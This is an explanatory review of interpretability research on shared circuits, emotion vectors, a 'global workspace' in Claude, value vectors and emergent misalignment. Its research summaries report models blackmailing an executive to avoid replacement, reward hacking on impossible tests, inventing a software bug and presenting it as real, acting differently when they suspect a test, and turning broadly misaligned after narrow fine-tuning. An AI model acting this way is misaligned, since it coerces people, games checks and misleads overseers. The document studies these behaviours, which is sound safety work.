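Addition is an exception and seems to use some machinery that other tasks don't. Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs, separating the parts both circuits shared from the parts found in only one. They included only parts that appeared in the circuits for all 1,000 of a task's prompts. For every task except addition, ablating the shared parts did the most damage. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

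In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Six random sets of similar size would almost never share even one component. One of the heads sends most of its attention to the marker that opens the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attends to the tokens each task depends on, including the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in the name task. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These heads look general-purpose, but the evidence is preliminary because it rests on where they attend in 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks compute.

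### Why the size of the unit matters

Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. Suppose addition depends on 100 of them and science questions depend on a different 100. Ablating the whole block would damage both tasks and correctly show that both use it, but only an experiment on individual neurons could show that they use different ones.

Some overlap between circuits is almost unavoidable in a model with so few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24. EAP-IG fills nearly all of those places with MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of them. Any two circuits that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and the name task were identical. The Llama and Qwen models have many more heads and show less overlap, so their results are more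 informative.

Neurons are a reasonable unit for this work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. This makes neuron circuits about as compact as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. But the neuron-level results have two limitations of their own.

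The first is that few neurons recur from one prompt to the next, so a task's neuron circuit describes only a small part of what happens on any one prompt. The name task is an extreme case, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated their tests with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and found almost the same specificity as with neurons. For the name task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts again left accuracy unchanged, but ablating each sentence's own most important features sharply reduced the probability of the right name. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

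Second, neuron circuits exclude attention, so induction heads and mover heads, the clearest known cases of shared machinery, cannot appear in them. The large neuron-level gaps are therefore evidence that tasks use different neurons within the same MLP blocks, but they don't show whether tasks share attention heads.

### Why the attribution method matters

EAP-IG and RelP often select different parts of a model for the same task. Their circuits of heads and blocks for the same task and model have an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks overlap more than that when the same method finds both, with an index of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. The choice of method changes the circuit more than the choice of task does. EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks and more parts from early layers, while RelP finds more of its circuit in later layers.

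Makou and colleagues found similar disagreement when they compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. The two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.28 and 0.60. In the larger models, ACDC's circuits kept at least 79% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept no more than 15%.

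Overlap figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The difference between blocks and neurons is more robust, because it appears with both attribution methods and both kinds of ablation.

### A common algorithm, or parts that every task needs?

Two tasks may depend on the same component because they involve the same steps, as the name and colour tasks seem to, or because the component does something that processing almost any text requires, such as turning tokens into a usable representation.

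Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of circuit reuse did not distinguish between these possibilities. Their results favour the second for most of the overlap they found, since addition and science questions have no obvious algorithm in common. The attention sink, for example, appears in every circuit, but its presence reveals little about any of the tasks.

Their criticism applies less to the GPT-2 Medium study than to a bare count of shared parts. Merullo and colleagues also checked that the heads did the same job in both tasks, and showed that a signal from the inhibition heads affected the mover heads in the same way. They compared only attention heads, so the general-purpose MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's circuits could not have inflated the 78% figure. The low overlap with the date task is further evidence that those heads do not appear in every circuit.

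Another approach is to test whether one task's circuit can perform a different task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) did this in five models with ten tasks. Half the tasks were formal, concerning the form of language, such as grammar, and half were functional, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits had little overlap, even between one formal task and another. But when the researchers kept only one task's circuit and disabled the rest of the model, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Circuits for functional tasks showed the reverse. This suggests that formal tasks may share mechanisms even though their circuits have few parts in common.

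### Circuits that vary with the input

Low overlap between tasks may not mean much if circuits for a single task also differ from one set of prompts to another. Makou and colleagues tested this by extracting 75 circuits for their word-copying task, varying only how common the words were in the models' training data. The circuits looked different for rare and common words. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of only 0.37, but two from the same band averaged 0.39, so most of the difference came from the extraction process.

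The differences had almost no effect on what the circuits could do. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band helped with the other bands nearly as much as with their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in the circuits for at least three of the five word sets recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Induction heads were concentrated in the connections common to all five sets, which in the largest model included all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern. Makou and colleagues call the apparent division of labour "phantom specialization". To check that their method could detect real specialisation, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the method detected the difference.

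A circuit extracted from several tasks can also hide differences in how the model does them. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and remembering which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that circuit reproduced 92% of the model's behaviour on arithmetic and 70% on the boxes. But it was mostly two circuits joined together. Only 28% of its connections were in both tasks' individual circuits, while 70% were in just one. A researcher who saw only the combined circuit could easily mistake it for a single shared mechanism.

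Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of prompts within a task. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in seven neither did. This is consistent with the word-copying result, because changing how common the words are leaves the task's steps the same, while adding a third person to a sentence or asking about the eighth box instead of the first may change them.

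These studies show that overlap alone is a poor measure of sharing. Two tasks can use the same computation even when their circuits overlap little, and a circuit that works on both tasks can contain two computations. Tests that transfer a circuit or a signal from one task to another give better evidence.

### What reuse implies about values

Reusing circuits across tasks makes value-neutrality possible. If a model had separate circuits for every task, the circuits used to write threats would not be used for harmless tasks, and there would be little reason to call them neutral.

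But the experiments above cannot show that the shared parts are neutral, because their tasks, such as adding numbers or picking the right name, involve no choice between better and worse conduct. Suppose every task needs a component that also raises the model's refusal score by 0.3 on every request. That component would belong to every task's circuit, and ablating it would damage every task, just as if it were neutral. Overlap and specificity would not reveal its effect on refusals, because they measure only how widely a model uses a part. A value-laden part would also be more serious if it were widely shared than if it were specialised, because it could affect much more of what the model does.

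Induction heads and mover heads are called neutral because researchers know that they copy whatever word the rest of the network directs them to. Researchers have no comparable account of the 14 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, which make up most of the machinery shared by its six tasks. Stronger evidence would come from testing tasks that use the same skill for opposite purposes, and from studying shared parts in situations where the model's conduct matters. Those parts include the workspace of general-purpose concepts that many tasks use and the attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying.

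The size of the unit also matters. A block with thousands of neurons can hold one feature that encourages caution and another that discourages it, so the block could look neutral even though some of its features are value-laden. Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to safety methods that alter directions in the activations than to those that alter entire components. A shared block is therefore too coarse a unit for deciding whether a model's machinery carries values, and its individual features are better to examine.

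## Do general-purpose concepts push a model toward particular choices?

Concepts such as desperation, France or fakery can matter in almost any kind of text, so the features that represent them are good candidates for shared machinery. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published two large studies of such features in 2026. The April study looked for features that represent emotions, and the July study looked for a small set of concepts that many parts of the network use at once.

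### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from a list of 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories, spread over 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its residual stream from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation over all the stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

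$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories share. The researchers also removed the directions that vary most in emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes interfered with the readings.

The emotion vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before Claude replies, and the "calm" vector becomes less active. The vectors' main axis runs from fear to joy and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since a simple model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

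To find out whether emotion vectors affect Claude's choices, researchers wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used to rank chess players by their wins. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

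These correlations could arise because fraud is a hostile subject. The researchers therefore steered with each vector on the words of half the activities and left the other half alone. They steered strongly, at a strength of 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as the average residual stream vector at that layer. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points would beat a previously equal one about 77% of the time. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

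The emotion vectors clearly shift stated preferences, but it is less clear which part of the model holds the preference. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data into tables" may amount to describing the task as blissful. A model that favours pleasant tasks would then choose it more often, and the preference for pleasant tasks would be in the later components that compare the options.

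### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

In the study's best-known experiment, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in a baseline 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

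Steering with "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 22% to 72% with more desperation and less calm, and fell to 0% with less desperation and more calm. Other emotions had less simple effects. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, as if the model had lost a reason to hesitate. Moderate anger also increased it, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

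The second experiment used coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was weak on the first attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked as the model considered a shortcut that worked only because of a quirk in the test data. Steering with "desperate" made this kind of exploit, called reward hacking, more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions?*, steering with "desperate" produced reward hacking even in scenarios where it does not typically occur.

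The two ways of increasing cheating affected Claude's writing differently. With less "calm", Claude wrote outbursts in capital letters and celebrated when the tests passed. With more "desperate", it cheated just as much, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed methodical and showed no emotion. Someone who monitored only the text would miss those cases.

Anthropic reports that Claude largely inherited the emotion vectors from pretraining, while post-training changed how they activate. After post-training, "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" were more active, and high-intensity emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" were less active. This is consistent with post-training keeping a set of shared concepts and changing when the model uses them. However, the comparison does not identify the upstream cause of these shifts.

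### Whose desperation is it?

The researchers extracted the vectors from stories about invented characters, so the vectors cannot represent only Claude's own state. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first activates while Claude reads emails in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet. It activates again, more strongly, when Claude reasons about its own replacement.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as local, meaning that they encode whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand. For eight prompts in which the user's feelings should differ from Claude's, the readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional tone well (r = 0.87). The same vectors therefore represent the user's emotion first and then the assistant's, and other parts of the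 model must track whose emotion it is.

This leaves two ways to read the steering results. The concept of desperation may itself push the model toward drastic action, or later components may use the concept to predict what a desperate character in this position would do, where that character is Claude. Human writing contains many desperate people who cheat and threaten, so a model that had learned to predict such writing would behave as the experiments found.

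The refusal formula from earlier helps separate the two. In that formula, $h$ was the output of a harm detector and $w$ was the weight a later decision gave it. Steering with "desperate" raises $h$. If blackmail then becomes more common, $w$ must be positive in that setting, but $w$ belongs to the later computation that uses the vector. Steering raised both blackmail and cheating, so $w$ was positive in two quite different tasks, though both put Claude itself under pressure. A harder test would add the same vector while Claude comforts a desperate user or writes about a desperate father who finally asks for help. If the vector made those replies gentler or the father more honest, the direction of its influence would depend on context.

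The anger result favours the second reading. If the anger vector simply promoted blackmail, stronger steering should produce more blackmail. Instead, strong steering produced a different act that an enraged person might well commit. This evidence is only suggestive, because very strong steering can also disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with the concept.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports similar evidence from an open model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which blackmails an executive about two-thirds of the time on one such prompt. The study found that the model's coming decision can be read from its activations, but steering along the direction that shows it most clearly, using standard methods, does not control the outcome. Steering along a nearby direction for "desperate versus calm" does. In this model, at least, the emotional state seems to influence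 the choice.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to calling any of this emotion. They argue that emotions involve both interpreting a situation flexibly and reorganising attention, speed and motivation in response. Human brains show variable patterns for the same emotion, so in their view a single consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned representation of the concept. They also argue that the vectors change what the model writes without reorganising how it processes information.

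The first objection supports treating the vectors as shared concepts and is compatible with all the steering results. The second is weaker. Attention heads use the residual stream to compute which tokens to attend to, so an emotion vector could in principle change the result, and researchers could measure whether it does. Sofroniew and colleagues had already limited their claim. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on human ones, say that the mechanism may be quite different, and do not claim that Claude feels anything.

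### The Jacobian lens

In the second Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked whether some concepts have a special role in the model because many different computations use them. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the human brain run separately and share a small amount of information through a common channel. They looked for something similar in Claude by searching for concepts that the model is in a position to put into words.

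Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation in a middle layer affects what the model may say now or later. For layer $\ell$, the lens is the matrix

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t' \geq t}\frac{\partial h_{\text{last}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Each fraction in the sum measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the last layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The researchers average these effects over all $N$ such pairs of positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. One text alone would mix the model's general readiness to mention a concept with the particular use that the text makes of it, and the averaging keeps the first. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step, whose matrix is $W_U$:

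$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list from the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer from outside Anthropic, applied the technique to a small Gemma model with a similar prompt and found "spiders" at the top of the list in three consecutive layers.

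Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few such directions can build.

### One representation, many readers

A concept that many circuits use should affect all of them. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in each. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit would not have changed all three answers.

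The edit worked less consistently in the full test, which used four kinds of concept and four questions for each. It produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best on countries and worst on number words, and failed most often when the original concept was barely active in the J-space before the edit. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the single-token directions may be a poor match for how it represents them.

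A separate comparison tested whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers split a direction for the unspoken middle step into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part carried only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part changed the answer 28% of the time, and this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space downstream.

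The weights are consistent with this. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space directions as to ordinary patterns. A small group of attention heads also carries J-space content between token positions. When the researchers ablated the top 1% of these heads, Claude's success at reporting a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Claude's ordinary predictions hardly changed when the top heads were ablated. Its top token differed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

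To test what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, judged grammar and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

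After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The same information can therefore exist both in a form that many tasks can use and in a form that serves only a routine task, and editing the first does not change the second. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, any search of the J-space could also miss a disposition that had become routine.

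### Disputes about the workspace

Much of the published criticism concerns consciousness. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. That dispute matters little here, because a concept can influence a model's choices whether or not anyone is aware of it.

Hoel's technical objections, which the newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* relays, are more relevant. An older method called the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to a middle layer, finds much of the same structure. The researchers drew the boundary between "workspace" layers and output layers after seeing the data. Running Anthropic's own code on open models shows no clear division into input, workspace and output layers.

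In their paper, Gurnee and colleagues concede the first two points and report that ablating a Jacobian lens direction disturbs the answer to a two-step question roughly twice as much as ablating the logit lens direction for the same word. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts the central claims and expects the lens to be useful but limited.

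In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose work on the brain inspired the study, asked for tests of two properties of the brain's workspace: information enters all at once or not at all, and only a few items fit. In response, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. They also gave the model lists of unrelated words and found that only about six were present at a time. Dehaene and Naccache took both results as signs of a limited-capacity system, although they were unsure how closely its limits resemble human ones.

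This doesn't contradict the finding that several computations can read a single representation, but it greatly weakens claims about the workspace's exact boundaries or about whether every language model has one.

### What a concept like "fake" does to conduct

France is an easy case because we wouldn't expect the concept of a country to make a model behave better or worse. Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on the blackmail scenario, this time with the released version of Sonnet 4.5. As the model read the emails, the J-space contained "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

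They then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this second kind, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Claude's reasoning stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13. Claude still refused in most runs, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation, so suspicion of a test was only one of its reasons for behaving well.

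In that scenario, the concept of fakery tilts Claude toward good conduct, but in other transcripts from Claude models it accompanies different behaviour. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, "fake" and "injection" filled the J-space and the model ignored the results. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, "fake" was active throughout the passage where it wavered over the deception. Both cases are readings without any intervention, so "fake" may not have affected what the model did. But the concept serves both to detect a trick and to carry one out, as value-neutral machinery should. Its restraining effect in the blackmail test would then come from what Claude does when it suspects a test.

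### The Assistant's point of view

The J-space already exists in the base model. To see what post-training adds, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a base model and its post-trained version on identical prompts. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says all the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still processing that sentence, its J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a safe dose of 1,000 mg, it contained "safely" and "safe". The base model's J-space contained "pain", "now" and "feels" in both cases.

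Nine prompts about bereavement gave a similar result. In each, the user mentioned a death in passing while asking for practical help, and both models replied with sympathy. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" were prominent in both models during the reply, but in the post-trained model they were already prominent while it processed the question. The base model evidently had these concepts and could use them, but post-training made the Assistant's reaction appear sooner.

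The post-trained model also showed signs of monitoring itself. When it played a character other than Claude, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of its turn, but never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. In another test, the researchers told both models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials, compared with 17% of the base model's, though they may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure to follow it.

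Such readings need care, because in a third test the J-space seemed to contain an objection that had no visible effect on the reply. The test used questions without an agreed answer on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers started the model's reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the J-space, far more than in the base model. Yet Sonnet 4.5 argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases and backtracked only once, to say that it had no preferences. In terms of the four senses of "value-laden", the objection is evaluative content without a tilt.

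These comparisons suggest that post-training changed what enters an existing workspace and when. They can't show that the concepts themselves stayed the same, because the lens gives two directions the same label if they promote the same word. Crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for two models, are better suited to checking that.

### Training the concepts without training the behaviour

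If Claude reasons with concepts that it could put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training on Claude Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model at a random turn in each of 10,000 tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained it to answer with a short reflection based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They trained the model only on the reflections, without rewarding or demonstrating better behaviour in the tasks, and the later tests did not ask for reflections.

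One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. The model then summarised its progress, and a grader scored the summary from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-plays in which hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user. Training greatly reduced dishonesty on both tests. The table also shows the results of ablating the directions for ethical and reflective words that had become more active after training.

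| Test | Model | Dishonesty score | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bug | After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | Before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instructions | After training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing 176 directions undid nearly all of the improvement in honesty but had no effect on the original model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The difference is also good evidence that training led the model to use these concepts in a situation where it had not been using them.

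The second test gives weaker support for that account. Ablating 63 directions made the original model more deceptive too, so these concepts were already limiting its deception. The gap between the two models was 0.33 without ablation and 0.25 with it, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on the ablated directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this part worked through other concepts in the workspace or through changes that the lens does not capture.

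The directions for honesty words such as "truth" and "transparent" are closer to being value-laden than those for "France" or "fake", because in both tests their activity pushed the trained model toward candour. However, lying convincingly also requires the concept of honesty, and neither test measured whether the same directions would help a model do that.

### Values from training and values from a prompt

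A model can express a value because its training left it with that tendency, or because a prompt tells it to. If both use the same internal mechanisms, the model can adopt a value as easily as it can adopt a role. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of expression in several open chat models, mainly from the Qwen and Llama families. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include benevolence, power and stimulation.

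They collected answers to 26,334 real user questions that bore on these values. For the intrinsic version the system prompt was empty, and for the prompted version it told the model to hold the value in question. Another language model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The value vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in the usual recipe for steering. To find what is special to the intrinsic vector, Han and colleagues subtracted the part of it that lies along the prompted one:

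$$v_{\text{int}}^{\perp} = v_{\text{int}} - \frac{\langle v_{\text{int}},\, v_{\text{prompt}} \rangle}{\langle v_{\text{prompt}},\, v_{\text{prompt}} \rangle}\, v_{\text{prompt}}$$

Swapping the two vectors gives the part specific to prompting. The researchers then looked for "value neurons", the MLP neurons whose output vectors lie most strongly in the plane spanned by the two value vectors. They sorted these neurons into shared, intrinsic-only and prompted-only groups by the direction of their output vectors.

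The two vectors for each value pointed in partly similar directions at every layer, and some neurons were shared. The shared neurons are weaker evidence than the similarity of the vectors, because the method always defines a shared axis and some neurons will probably lie near it. However, both vectors come from answers that discuss the same value and so contain similar words. The best evidence is that steering with either kind of vector made the models express the value more strongly in questionnaires and in dilemmas where values conflicted. Vectors from English text also worked in other languages, so they capture more than English vocabulary.

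Of the parts that were not shared, the intrinsic-only part made the wording of answers more varied. The prompted-only part made the model follow instructions more closely, even in translation and in jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model out of its safety training. Prompted vectors were also better at steering, perhaps partly because of this effect.

When an experiment extracts a disposition by telling a model to adopt it, the resulting direction can combine the value with a general readiness to follow instructions. If a researcher steered with the prompted vector for power and the model then complied with a harmful request, the researcher might blame the love of power, even though the instruction-following part alone could have caused the compliance.

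## Why does training on one narrow fault spread to unrelated behaviour?

Fine-tuning can give a model a disposition that none of its training examples show and no user asks for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but on questions unrelated to code it also sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data. They published a fuller study in *Nature* in January 2026.

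According to Nature Asia's Japanese press notice, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Betley's team picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure afterwards, because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the behaviour spreads.

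Betley's team also ran a control that kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared in models fine-tuned on this version. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not cause it either. The vulnerable code is almost the same in the harmful and the educational data, so learning to write it cannot explain why a model praises dictators. The difference must come from what the code means in context.

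### Two explanations for the spread

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, names two families of explanation. On the inference account, bad answers are evidence about who is writing them. The model already represents different kinds of author, and training shifts it toward a worse kind. The shift affects unrelated behaviour because the model uses that representation everywhere. On the accumulation account, each training step moves the weights in directions that help with the narrow task. Some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour, and these side effects add up.

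The best-developed version of the inference account comes from three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text by and about many kinds of people and characters, a base model has to represent their traits. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose lines the model then writes in a chat. To predict what a training example will do, one should ask what sort of character would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In its strictest form, the idea is that fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule over characters $c$:

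$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest programmer includes a vulnerability in 2% of answers and a malicious one in 80%. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice rises to 29%, and after two it is 94%. If the user asked for vulnerable code to teach a class, both characters would supply it 80% of the time, and the probability of malice would stay at 1%. The formula therefore reproduces the result of the educational control.

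The persona selection model also explains why inoculation prompting can work. In this technique, developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. Marks and colleagues think a strict Bayesian reading of the model goes somewhat too far, and they are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour it covers.

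A result by Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) fits either account. They compared a general solution, in which the model behaves badly everywhere, with a narrow one, in which it gives bad advice on a single topic. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang's team looked for a narrower solution themselves by fine-tuning one Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule made the model behave meaningfully better on other topics at a similar or lower training loss.

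The dispute is over why the general solution should be easier. If the network already represents a reckless character, training only has to strengthen that representation, whereas "reckless about money and careful about everything else" needs an extra condition. This argument applies Jessica Taylor's point about goals to characters. On the accumulation account, the general solution is easy for reasons unrelated to characters. Deciding between these two explanations requires evidence from inside the model.

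### Features for villains and satirists

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for that evidence in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned the model on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

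To see what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

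The strongest is the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active when a user tries to get the model to play a persona without rules. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

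Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, such as mock advice and scathing reviews. Steering with a satire feature produced factual errors, while steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors. Fine-tuned models differed in a similar way depending on their training data. GPT-4o therefore has no single feature that controls all harmful behaviour, and "persona" covers several characters and tones of voice.

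Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism that follows from this, in which training strengthens a character who would give the bad answers. A villain or a satirist is more likely than a helpful expert to tell someone never to see a doctor, so strengthening either character makes the bad training answers more probable and lowers the training loss. The model then also picks up the character's other habits.

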